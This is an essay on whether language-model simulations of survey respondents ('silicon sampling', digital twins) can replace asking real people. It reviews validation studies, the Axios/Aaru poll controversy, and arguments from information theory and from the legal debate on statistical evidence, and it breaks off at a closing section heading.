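# Can predictions of how people would respond replace asking them?

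## What it means to let a prediction stand in for an answer

People who make decisions for others can learn how those others will react by asking them or by predicting. A minister can hold a consultation or trust an adviser's sense of the public, and a company can run a survey or rely on its sales staff. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have provided a new and far cheaper way to predict. A language model told to answer as a certain kind of person will complete a whole questionnaire. A company can repeat this thousands of times, with different people described in the instructions, and publish the totals as percentages. Practitioners call the method silicon sampling, synthetic sampling or AI polling. Pollsters, statisticians and the companies that sell it disagree about whether it can replace asking people.

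The disagreement reached a wider public in March 2026. On 19 March the news site Axios published *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with the founder of a maternal health centre at Heartland Forward, an American nonprofit. Axios supported the interview with new findings that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The findings came from Aaru, a New York start-up that had questioned only simulated people. Axios did not mention this at first, but later added an editor's note and a description of Aaru as an AI simulation firm.

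The majorities behind the sentence were narrow. Heartland Forward's summary of results, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), put trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%. Those figures were for trust in them as messengers on maternal health, which is not quite the same as trust in one's own doctor. Heartland Forward's press release (2026) went further, saying that nearly 60% of Americans "report direct or secondhand experience" of complications in pregnancy or childbirth, though the figure was a prediction about events in people's lives and no American had reported anything. Twelve days after the interview, Axios cited another output of the same simulation, on the nonprofit's authority, that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue.

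The Axios case mixes two questions, what people would say if asked and what they did say. A prediction can correctly answer the first, but only a record of real answers can settle the second. In *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, a New York Times essay reprinted by the Straits Times, Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht called it "unequivocally false" to say on the basis of an AI survey that most people trust their doctors. That seems slightly off, because the statement may well be true. But Axios's first readers had no way to know that it wasn't based on anyone's answers, so they had no reason to wonder how far off the prediction might be. An error of three percentage points could be enough to erase a majority of 52.6%.

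Three terms help keep the two questions apart. The affected people are those whose lives a decision changes and whose responses are in question. An observed response is an answer, choice or objection that comes from one of them. A simulated response is a model's prediction of what a person or group would answer, presented as an answer. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, makes the same distinction in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). It describes an AI-generated response as an approximation of what a person might say, not an observation of anyone saying it. It wants every study that uses AI to disclose its number of human respondents, which is zero for the maternal health poll.

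### How a model produces a simulated response

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a given text continues. To get a simulated response from it, a researcher first writes a persona, a description of the person the model should answer as. *AI polls are fake polls* (2026), an article on Nate Silver's forecasting site Silver Bulletin, gives the example of a white, college-educated woman who lives in Utah and makes $70,000 a year. The researcher then adds a survey question with its answer options. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the software draws one as the simulated response.

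A single draw is of little use, so the researcher repeats the process, with the same persona or with thousands of different ones, and adds up the answers. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability that the Utah woman says she trusts her doctor. Ten draws might give five yeses or seven, but ten thousand will give a share very close to 60%. That 60% is the model's own probability, and it may be far from the share of such women in Utah who would say yes.

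Commercial systems add more material. According to *AI polls are fake polls*, Aaru feeds its simulated people the news they would probably consume. Electric Twin, a British competitor, uses its customers' own data about the audience. It makes several predictions for each simulated person with different models and instructions, then averages them.

The polling organisation Pew Research Center has described in unusual detail how it simulated survey respondents. For tests in 2026, its researchers created artificial counterparts of members of Pew's survey panel, 6,700 in the largest test. The instructions for each counterpart listed the member's age, education, race, household income, county, religious attendance, past votes and similar facts, along with 71 further items from a survey the member had taken in 2025. The researchers also had a model, GPT-5.1, comment on each profile in the role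 of a social scientist, to draw out what the list left implicit, and added the comments to the instructions. The model then took the survey as each counterpart, one question at a time, and each answer was added to the instructions so that later answers could be consistent with earlier ones. The model took the survey in Spanish for members who had done so, and questions and options appeared in the same order for the model as for the member. The researchers then applied survey weights and computed percentages, as they would for a real poll.

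Every step involves a choice, and the choice of model alone can change the result substantially. In *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), Pew's researchers ran the same survey with two models. Among real panel members, 69% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted 70% and GPT-5.1 predicted 100%. GPT was closer on whether the big issues facing the country have clear solutions, where the figure was 56% among panel members, 57% from GPT and 25% from Opus. Someone with only the simulated figures could not have known which model was more accurate on each question.

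Pew's counterparts are digital twins, simulated respondents that are each built from one real person's earlier answers or interviews. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a twin as a language model combined with rich information on a particular individual. The woman in Utah, by contrast, is a persona built from demographics and describes nobody in particular. Researchers can check such personas only in bulk, for instance by comparing their average answer to a question with the average human answer, the item mean. With a twin, they can put the same question to the original person and compare the two answers. The twin also contains some real evidence about that person, though it concerns other questions and an earlier date. Gallup builds twins from interviews and survey answers, then pools them so that their combined answers approximate those of a random sample.

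Developers of AI systems use a third kind of predictor, which usually has no persona. They show people pairs of outputs from a system, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate the system's outputs. The reward model gives each output a score, and in the usual design the difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a rater would prefer one output to the other. The developers then train the main system to earn high scores, using far more outputs than any group of people could read. A reward model produces a number rather than an answer like a persona's, but its prediction still replaces a judgement that nobody was asked to make.

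### Three uses

The most ambitious use is to replace people after a validation on other questions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this validate-then-simulate in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. A researcher collects human answers in one setting, shows that the model's answers resemble them closely enough, and then uses the model in a related setting where no human answers exist. Suppose a retailer's personas match its customers on forty questions about groceries, and the retailer then asks the personas a forty-first. It has human answers only to the first forty, so to rely on the last answer it must assume that the new question resembles the old ones in whatever made the model succeed. Hullman and colleagues show that researchers differ widely in how far they extend this assumption. Some change only a detail, such as the number of rounds in a game, while others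 propose to simulate people of the past, whom nobody can ask.

A more modest use is to decide what to ask people next. Rothschild and colleagues describe having a model fill in a survey repeatedly before it goes out, to find ambiguous wording or a branch that leads nowhere. A team with twenty versions of a vaccination message can have a model rank them, then test only the best few on people. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks such forecasts could supplement the small pilot studies that researchers run before an expensive experiment, and reports that GPT-4 ranked treatments well in a large test even though it roughly doubled the size of their effects. Errors do less harm here because people still give the final answer. But if the model wrongly ranks a good message eighteenth, the team never tests it on people and so won't discover the mistake.

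Simulated responses can also supplement a human sample, the real people whose responses a researcher collects for comparison or correction. The crude way is to pool the two, which carries any error in the simulated responses into the total. The Public Sentiment Institute, a small American pollster, did this when it added 114 AI agents to 373 human respondents, making nearly a quarter of its sample simulated. *AI polls are fake polls* reports that even a co-founder of Electric Twin did not find this especially defensible. The careful way is statistical calibration, which uses the human sample to measure and remove the error in the simulated responses. Hullman and colleagues favour it because, under assumptions a researcher can state and defend, it keeps the model's bias out of the estimate while the extra predictions make the estimate more precise.

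### How this differs from what pollsters already do

Companies that sell simulations correctly point out that pollsters model their data too. Weatherby and Recht give the example of a survey whose respondents are 80% Republican and 20% Democratic in a country that the pollster believes is evenly split. The pollster then weights the answers, counting each Republican for less and each Democrat for more. If 30% of the Republicans and 70% of the Democrats favour some policy, weighting raises overall support from 38% to 50%. This 12-point shift depends on the pollster's judgement. When Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data in 2016, their results differed by up to five points.

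Still, weighting only changes how much a real person's answer counts. The Democrat who said she favours the policy counts two and a half times instead of once.

Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) is harder to distinguish from simulation because it does produce estimates for groups that a survey barely reached. A statistician fits a model to all the survey answers, uses it to predict opinion in each combination of characteristics such as age, education and state, and then combines the predictions, weighting each by the number of people in that group. Rothschild and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but stress that MRP has explicit assumptions that a critic can inspect, while a language model extrapolates in ways nobody can readily see. A more important difference may be that MRP can't produce an estimate without human answers to the question. A language model can, and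 the percentage it produces looks just like one based on a thousand interviews.

Some publishers of polling averages, including Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne, exclude MRP as well as simulated respondents. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) rejects estimates from purely statistical models and any poll that includes simulated respondents. On this view, MRP and simulation both forecast what a poll would find, and even good forecasts should be kept separate from polls.

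### Where simulation is in use, and the positions on it

Market research is probably the largest use of simulated respondents. A drinks company deciding whether to advertise regular or cherry cola, an example from Mother Jones, can now buy simulated customers from Qualtrics, an established survey company, or from newer firms such as Synthetic Users. Gallup has worked with the start-up Simile on a thousand digital twins for clients. In politics, most of the evidence comes from the sellers. In *It's kind of like magic*, Key (2026) reports Aaru's claim that its technology helps to select candidates. She also describes a tool being developed for a British mayoral race that would suggest topics to canvassers street by street, and cites a Spectator report that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff in Downing Street, was experimenting with synthetic voters. But the co-founder of the company behind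 the canvassing tool told her that policymakers have little interest in synthetic data because it lacks credibility. Developers of AI products also have one language model play the customer while they test another, so that they find faults before real customers do.

People take four positions on replacing real responses with simulated ones. Some support it once a model has performed well in tests against real responses. Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist who worked on a test of Electric Twin's system, said in comments carried by CMOtech UK that a synthetic audience "can stand in for a human panel". FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin argue that a simulation adds no new evidence about people, however many simulated respondents it contains. Hullman and colleagues hold that simulated answers can support firm conclusions only when they are corrected with real ones, though they welcome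 uncorrected simulation for exploring ideas. Others hold that feedback from real people does things no prediction can. Pew Research Center implies this when it grants that AI may come to imitate answers more accurately but still treats asking real people as a core point of polling.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) found errors in Pew's digital twins. Better models with smaller errors would strengthen the case for replacement, but they would not settle the matter for everyone. FiftyPlusOne already expects that very accurate emulation of human behaviour may be possible, perhaps soon, and still refuses to count the results as polls.

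## The case for replacement once a model has been validated

People who favour replacement see little reason to reject an accurate simulation. A drinks company would interview customers about cherry cola only to learn how many would buy it. If a simulation reliably gives the right number, it's unclear what the company would gain by also questioning two thousand people. The general idea, which philosophers call reliabilism, is roughly that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right.

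Surveys are less reliable than their reputation suggests. Most people pollsters contact never answer. Some of those who answer online click at random to earn the fee, and *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a draft research agenda from a large group of social scientists, adds that AI agents can now mimic human respondents. Even honest people give inconsistent answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 Americans the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and got the same answer only 79.5% of the time. In Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), the psychologist Igor Grossmann pointed out that any social science study has to show that its sample represents people at large.

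Put together, the argument is this:

1. A survey is evidence of what people think because its results usually come close to the truth.
2. On some kinds of question, a model's predictions come as close to the truth as a survey's results do.
3. So on a new question of one of those kinds, the prediction is as good a guide as a survey would be.

The prediction is also far cheaper. *AI Behavioral Science* estimates that a simulated interview takes a few seconds and costs a few pennies. Simulations can also be used where surveys can't. Hullman and colleagues list proposals to simulate political elites, small minorities, and riskier versions of the Stanford prison experiment, the 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. *Exploring the Frontiers of LLMs in Psychological Applications* (2024) summarises the case for substitution made by Dillion and colleagues, who also wanted to use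 models in experiments that are unsuitable for people. This argument has some merit, since a hospital that wants better words for telling parents about a stillbirth can't decently try out twenty versions on bereaved parents.

### The founding results

Whether predictions are close enough to the truth has to be tested. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which introduced silicon sampling, tested it on American elections. The researchers wrote short first-person descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, covering traits such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They gave each description to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, followed by the words "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probability it assigned to each candidate's name.

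The descriptions are there because GPT-3 learned from internet text, whose writers don't resemble the electorate. If V is a vote and B a person's background, the method estimates

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

summing over all backgrounds. The model supplies only P(V | B), the chance of a vote given a background. The real survey supplies P(B), how common each background is.

GPT-3 predicted that 39.1% of the survey's two-party voters chose Mitt Romney in 2012, and 40.4% reported doing so. For Donald Trump, it predicted 43.2% in 2016, when 47.7% reported voting for him, and 47.2% in 2020, when 41.2% did. Across individuals, predicted and reported votes correlated at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years. The model's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 result.

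Argyle and colleagues call the gaps in the totals relatively small, which seems generous. A six-point error in Trump's share is a twelve-point error in the margin, and it came in the year with the highest correlation. The correlations are also less impressive because the descriptions included the person's party. The model was right 97% of the time for strong partisans, but assuming that they vote for their own party would work about as well. For pure independents in 2020, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Another test, whose simulated half cost $29, provides stronger evidence. GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

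Park and colleagues predicted the answers of individuals rather than groups. An AI interviewer talked with each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours about their life story, family, work and politics. A language model then used each transcript to answer as that participant on the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes. The first version of the study, in 2024, became famous for its 85% figure, which means that the model was 85% as accurate at predicting participants' answers as the participants were at repeating them two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this doesn't mean the model got 85% of the answers right.

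The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026, and reports the raw figures, which are easier to interpret:

| How the answer was predicted | Matches the person's answer | As a share of the 79.5% retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
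| Twin from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always giving the most common answer, without knowing anything about the individual, already scores 75% on the scale that made the study famous. A twin can therefore show knowledge of a person only between 75% and 100%, and 85% is less than halfway up that range. The best prompted twin in the current version gets about two-thirds of the way up, which is a real achievement. The demographic simulations, which most companies could build without interviewing anyone, score barely above 75%.

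A good model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person's own retest answers do. Suppose a woman would say yes to some question on nine days out of ten. Her answers on two different days will agree 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. This helps the case for replacement, but it also means that a model that only matches the retest figure may still be missing something about the person.

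Two further results limit what the twins can replace. In five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. The interviews had improved predictions of people's opinions, but they didn't improve predictions of these choices. Each twin also depends on a real person who sat through an interview and surveys, for which Park and colleagues paid $60. A fifth of the transcript, chosen at random, was enough for 67.1% accuracy, so shorter interviews may do. Still, a company has to interview its customers before twins can replace later conversations with them.

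Toubia and colleagues built twins from questionnaires alone. Their dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. In the last round, participants repeated 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement and a pricing study, according to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026). Participants matched their earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy, and Hullman and colleagues report that the twins' accuracy was 88% of that, or about 72%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Park's because the measure gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions.

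### Do simulated experiments lead to the same conclusions?

Decision-makers often care less about what people think now than about what would change their minds. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. A treatment effect is a difference in average answers, for example between people who read a message about vaccination and people who didn't. GPT-4 simulated people in each condition, and the simulated differences had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. According to Technology Networks' *AI Offers New Ways To Simulate Human Subjects in Social Science Research*, the model did as well as human experts even on studies published after its training period, so the result is hard to attribute to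 memorization.

A correlation ignores scale, though. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the true value. GPT-4's errors were roughly of this kind. Such predictions can help a health department pick the best message, but not decide whether any of them is worth the money. The study appeared in Nature in July 2026. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on it in the German newspaper taz, adds that the predictions were much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments, which observe people outside a survey. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had more success in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, where they predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, though they did worse on complex social issues.

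The largest replication is less encouraging than its headline result suggests. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 to repeat the 156 experiments in 50 articles drawn at random from five leading psychology and management journals. All the experiments described a situation in words and asked for a reaction. The researchers excluded any that depended on a participant's own experiences, physical measurements or group work. For each experiment, they generated as many simulated participants as there had been real ones, showed each only one condition, and ran the original statistical analysis.

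Where the original study found a statistically significant main effect, meaning a difference due to one factor alone, the models reproduced its direction and significance in 73% to 81% of cases. The rate was 46% to 63% for interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. GPT-4 reproduced 76.8% of main effects in studies without race as a variable, but 41.5% in studies with it. Simulated effects were two to three times too large. Where the original study found no significant effect, the models still produced one in 68% to 83% of cases.

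That last range weakens the 81% as evidence for the models. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, half of them right, and a model that gives a significant result for 76% of the right ones and 76% of the wrong ones, which is within both ranges. The researcher will get 38 significant results for right ideas and 38 for wrong ones, and will know no more than before about which are which. However, a null result in a human study doesn't prove that there is no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models, which don't get tired or distracted, may pick up subtle effects that noise hides in people. But simulated participants may equally vary too little, so that trivial differences come out as significant.

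The study does support the narrower claim that models tend to get the direction of an effect right. If their effects had pointed in random directions, they could have matched at most about half of the originals. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports similar evidence from media research, where simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 27% of interactions. These results give a company some reason to trust simulated participants on whether an advert works, but little reason to trust them on whether it works better on older women than on younger ones.

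Two studies from 2026 test more directly whether someone with only simulated data would reach the same conclusions. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, took an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label and some without. They had three models answer in place of each participant and ran the same analyses on the models' answers as on people's. People rated headlines that favoured their own side about half a point higher, on a scale of 0 to 10, than headlines that favoured the other side. The gap was 86% as large with GPT-5.2 and 36% as large with Gemma, a small model from Google. It vanished with Llama, a still smaller model from Meta. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 17% in Llama's. A researcher using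 GPT-5.2 would therefore have reached much the same conclusions as with people, while one using Llama would have greatly overestimated the labels' effect. This is a single experiment, and Hoq and Weninger hold that researchers must establish agreement between models and people separately for each hypothesis. If they are right, there is little room for replacement, because establishing agreement on a new hypothesis requires asking people.

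Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, looked at a common marketing decision, which group to target. They used four models of very different sizes to simulate answers to an American and an international survey from demographic personas. The simulated answers would have sent a team to the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones (up to 72%). For comparison, they also built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. No model beat the best such baseline at predicting individuals, and on the international questions the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The result covers only demographic personas, and twins based on interviews might well do better. But it suggests that anyone with enough human data to validate such a simulation should first check whether a simple table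 made from the same data would be enough.

### From "matched there" to "will match here"

Validating a model on questions people have already answered is useful mainly because it may justify using the model on new ones. Argyle and colleagues made the original case for this inference, arguing that once researchers have established a model's fidelity for a given topic, they can use it "prior to or in the absence of human data". Most of the uses they had in mind were modest, such as trying out wordings before a real survey. Others have since claimed much more. Binz and colleagues, quoted by Hullman and colleagues, claim that their model can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language.

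A model's accuracy on past questions can justify trusting it on new ones. Suppose a retailer's personas came within three points of its customers' answers on each of forty questions about groceries. If the forty-first question is a random draw from the same pool as the other forty, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the personas miss by more than three points on no more than about 7% of the pool, which is a stronger assurance than many surveys offer.

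The random draw is the problem, because decision-makers tend to ask about something new, such as a product launch, a scandal, or a tax that nobody has proposed before. The customers also have to be the same sort of people, in the same frame of mind, as when the retailer validated the personas. The model has to be the same too, and Bickley warns that providers can change or retire theirs without notice. If the forty answers were available to the model in training or to whoever wrote its instructions, the match partly reflects copying.

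How safely a validated method can be used on new questions varies a great deal. One of the better cases comes from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, which had models react in free text to ideas for personal-care products and converted the text into ratings. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, across 57 such surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked the products with about 90% of the reliability that people show on a retest. Another toothpaste is probably a lot like the products already tested, so using the method on it looks safe. In contrast, Sun and colleagues' simulated Americans matched the real 2020 vote very closely, but according to the online review *AI-generated survey data*, the same method matched the human answers on only one of ten other multiple-choice questions, so its success on the vote was a poor guide to the rest.

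Defenders can fairly reply that everyone who measures anything makes a similar leap. Pollsters trust this year's weights because similar weights worked at earlier elections, and sometimes they turn out to be wrong. So it seems that a critic can't reject simulation just because it relies on induction. How much to trust a simulation depends on how far the new case is from the tested ones, and *AI Behavioral Science* recommends less confidence as that distance grows. It also notes that when people are hard to reach, the shortage of human data makes simulating them attractive but also makes the simulation hardest to check. Likewise, the less a hospital can ask the bereaved parents, the less it can know about whether its model of them is any good.

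### Better models, and better than whom?

Supporters of replacement can reply that most of these failures belong to old models. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-3 from 2020. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Anthis, who thinks the method promising, said that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Some improvements have already arrived. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model further on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for experiments it had never seen came 36% closer to the real spread of answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system small enough to run on a laptop. On questions held back from training, its predicted percentages were off by about 4.5 points in total variation,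 compared with 5.1 for a statistical model based on demographics. Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. But the questions came from survey families that the system had trained on, so this is again a test on questions similar to ones already asked.

General progress in AI has helped only a little. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* also tested two successive versions of Claude. The newer version had an error of 3.3 points on new questions, compared with 3.7 for the older one, but was slightly worse at predicting the direction of differences between groups. In the *When Synthetic Users Fail* tests, larger models exaggerated the differences between groups at least as much as the smallest one did. Park's interview-based twins reached 85% of retest accuracy in the 2024 version and 87% with a model two years newer,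 although the two versions may not have been scored on exactly the same questions. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the figure to 92%. Information about the particular person seems to matter more than the model's capability, and somebody has to collect that information from the person.

Defenders also reply that a model's accuracy should be compared with that of whatever would otherwise guide the decision, which in most cases is not a survey. A minister with a week to choose a policy relies on advisers, and a start-up relies on its founder's hunch. The models do well by that standard. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 equalled or surpassed human forecasters at predicting the results of experiments, and taz notes that the humans overestimated effects too. It would be odd to forbid a minister to consult a model while allowing a guess by an adviser who is no more accurate.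 Bickley reports that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, but it supports a different replacement from the one that Aaru and its competitors sell. If a model predicts the public's responses as well as an expert does, it can replace or supplement the expert's guesses, which nobody ever published as polls.

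## The case that a simulation adds no new evidence about the people

Some critics of simulation think a language model provides no new evidence about voters, however many it imitates. In their view, the model is like an adviser whom a minister asks how voters will take a new tax. She learns what the adviser thinks about voters. If she asks again the next day and gets the same reply, she learns nothing more about them, because the adviser hasn't spoken to any in the meantime. The objection is about where the answers come from, so it applies even to a very accurate model.

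### The information argument

A simulated response depends on the model's training, the persona, the question and a random draw. It doesn't depend on what the person thinks today. Call the person's present opinion O, everything that went into the model and its instructions D, and the simulated response S. The software computes S from D and a random number that has nothing to do with the person, so

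P(O | D, S) = P(O | D).

Someone who had already worked out everything D implies about the opinion would have no reason to change their estimate after seeing S. This follows from the same reasoning as the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data contain about something else.

Suppose 60% of the real women who fit the description of the Utah woman trust their doctors, and the model has this figure exactly right. If the model simulates one of these women and answers yes, the chance that she trusts her doctor is still 60%, because the model answers yes 60% of the time whatever she thinks. If a pollster asks her and she says yes, the chance rises to 93%, assuming people report their trust correctly nine times out of ten.

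For the argument to work, D has to include every input. If a company adjusts its instructions until its personas match a real poll, that poll becomes part of D, and some of the personas' later accuracy comes from the people who answered it. The interview used to build a digital twin is also part of D, so the twin can reproduce what the person revealed in the interview but can't reveal anything more about them.

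More simulated respondents don't help either. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes a researcher who has answers from 100 Hispanic members of Generation Z and wants more. It compares adding synthetic respondents to copying and pasting the 100 to make 200. If the answers split evenly, the margin of error for 100 people is about ten points either way. With 200 rows, the calculated margin falls to about seven, although the researcher has heard from nobody new. The comparison fits best when the synthetic respondents come from a program trained only on those 100 answers. A language model also draws on outside text, which may move the estimate closer to the truth or further away, but the smaller margin of error is unjustified in both cases.

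Chris Chapman, a user researcher who has worked at Microsoft and Google, argues in slides hosted by the survey-software firm Sawtooth Software that statistical inference can't evaluate synthetic data at all. He is right that the usual margin of error can't do this. It describes how far a random sample's answers are likely to be from the population's. Applied to simulated respondents, it only describes how far their answers are likely to be from the model's own probabilities. But researchers can still apply ordinary statistics to the gap between simulated and real answers, so Chapman's claim seems too broad.

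### What a model can draw out

The best reply is that nobody has worked out everything D implies. The training data include a large part of what people have written on the internet. The minister hasn't read it, and couldn't have worked out everything it implies if she had. So, given only what she knows, she may have good reason to change her mind about the voters when she sees a simulated response. Mathematicians likewise learn from proofs, even though a proof only shows what the axioms already implied.

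Another article in Quirk's describes how this might work for a question about a city's public transport. The model can combine common sense with what its training data contain about transport in that city or, failing that, in similar cities. A consultant would do much the same thing more slowly.

Some ethicists have proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, which would use an unconscious patient's messages and records to predict which treatment the patient would choose. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) criticises the idea, but accepts that a model should be able to identify a preference if the records contain enough clues, such as remarks about treatment or relevant religious values. A daughter who never read her mother's emails could learn from such a model that her mother dreaded feeding tubes.

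The reply succeeds in cases like this, but it implies that the evidence was in the emails and the model only helped the daughter find it. If her mother changed her mind in hospital last week and told nobody, no model can infer that from the emails. The benefit also runs out once the minister has the model's estimate. Running the model again gives her only another random draw, and a second model trained on much the same text provides little independent evidence.

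The lack of new evidence matters less the more a simulation's inputs already determine people's answers. In Argyle and colleagues' test, asking strong partisans how they voted would have added little to GPT-3's predictions, but those predictions left nearly everything about pure independents' votes unknown.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) shows how much a realistic simulation can depend on earlier polling. Simulated publics usually vary too little within each political party, and the paper's method corrects this by giving simulated people stable differences from others in their party. To calibrate it, a researcher needs the target population's overall answers, and the main results also require a breakdown by party. The simulated public's percentages are therefore accurate partly because someone has already asked real people. The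 paper concludes that a simulated public is "no substitute for a survey in substantive inference".

### Would the answer have been different?

A long debate about statistics in court raises a similar problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses two cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The probability that the company is responsible is 70% in both cases, yet courts will typically accept the witness's testimony and reject the market share as evidence.

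Enoch and colleagues use sensitivity to explain the difference. A belief is sensitive if the believer would probably not have held it if it were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same. Their other example is a stadium event attended by a thousand people, only ten of whom bought tickets. John attended, and the chance that he is a gatecrasher is 99%. But a court that convicted him on those figures alone would also have convicted him if he had bought a ticket.

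Similarly, a simulated response would often be the same even if the person's opinion were different. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the Utah woman trusts her doctor. If she had lost that trust after a bad appointment last Tuesday, she would have told a pollster so, but the model would have made the same prediction from the same persona.

But it matters how she would have come to think otherwise. If she had distrusted doctors since childhood, she would probably have mentioned it in a two-hour interview about her life, and a twin built from the interview would have given a different answer. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) helps explain why. In its example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and the only evidence against the Red Cab company is that it runs six in ten of the cabs in town. Thomson suspects that people find such evidence inadequate because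 it lacks a causal connection with the accident. Testimony from a witness who saw a red cab would have that connection, because the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. Evidence that a drunk Red Cab driver crashed four blocks further on would also have it, because his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

A twin can have the second sort of connection, since lifelong distrust would explain both what the woman said in the interview and what she thinks now. A demographic persona is usually more like the share of cabs. But the distinction isn't sharp, because a trait in the persona, such as going to church every week, may cause some of a person's opinions.

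Thomson also argues that the difference matters because it affects what people are entitled to tell each other. Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, so Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose. Alfred still shouldn't say "I know you are going to lose" and advise him to throw the tickets away, because Bert would think Alfred had inside information. On Thomson's view, people who say they know something invite others to rely on it, so they need something close to a guarantee, especially when a mistake could do serious harm. Without one, they can say that it is highly probable. Axios could likewise have written that a model predicted that most people trust their doctors.

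Enoch and colleagues would not give up accuracy for sensitivity. They imagine choosing a legal system for one's children, where one option convicts only on sensitive evidence and the other doesn't always require it but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they call the opposite choice a kind of fetishism. They still want courts to be wary of bare statistics, but for a practical reason to do with incentives. If attending the event is enough to get John convicted, buying a ticket won't protect him, so he has less reason to buy one.

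If a simulation were more accurate than a survey on some question, its insensitivity to changes in people's views would be a poor reason to reject it, which helps the case for replacing surveys. But a decision-maker needs reason to believe that the simulation is more accurate on this question now. Past accuracy is weaker evidence of that when people may have changed their minds since the simulation's inputs were collected.

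The medical version is harder to settle by accuracy alone. According to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, a predictor based on demographics might predict an unconscious patient's wishes better than most relatives do, provided the wishes aren't too unusual. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, imagines an extreme use, which he stresses nobody advocates. A patient has left written instructions refusing palliative care in exactly her present circumstances. The hospital gives it to her anyway, because 99.94% of people with her demographics would want it.

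She seems to have a complaint even though the hospital may well be right about what she wants. Suppose people write down the opposite of what they want one time in a hundred. People who want palliative care are so much more common that, of all the people like her who refuse it in writing, about 94% would really want it. Sharadin concludes only that anyone troubled by bare statistics in court should be troubled here too. Her complaint may be more about her authority over her own treatment than about evidence. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) similarly holds that even a prediction from extensive personal data differs in kind from a preference that someone has formed and authorised others to use.

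### From one bus to a whole population

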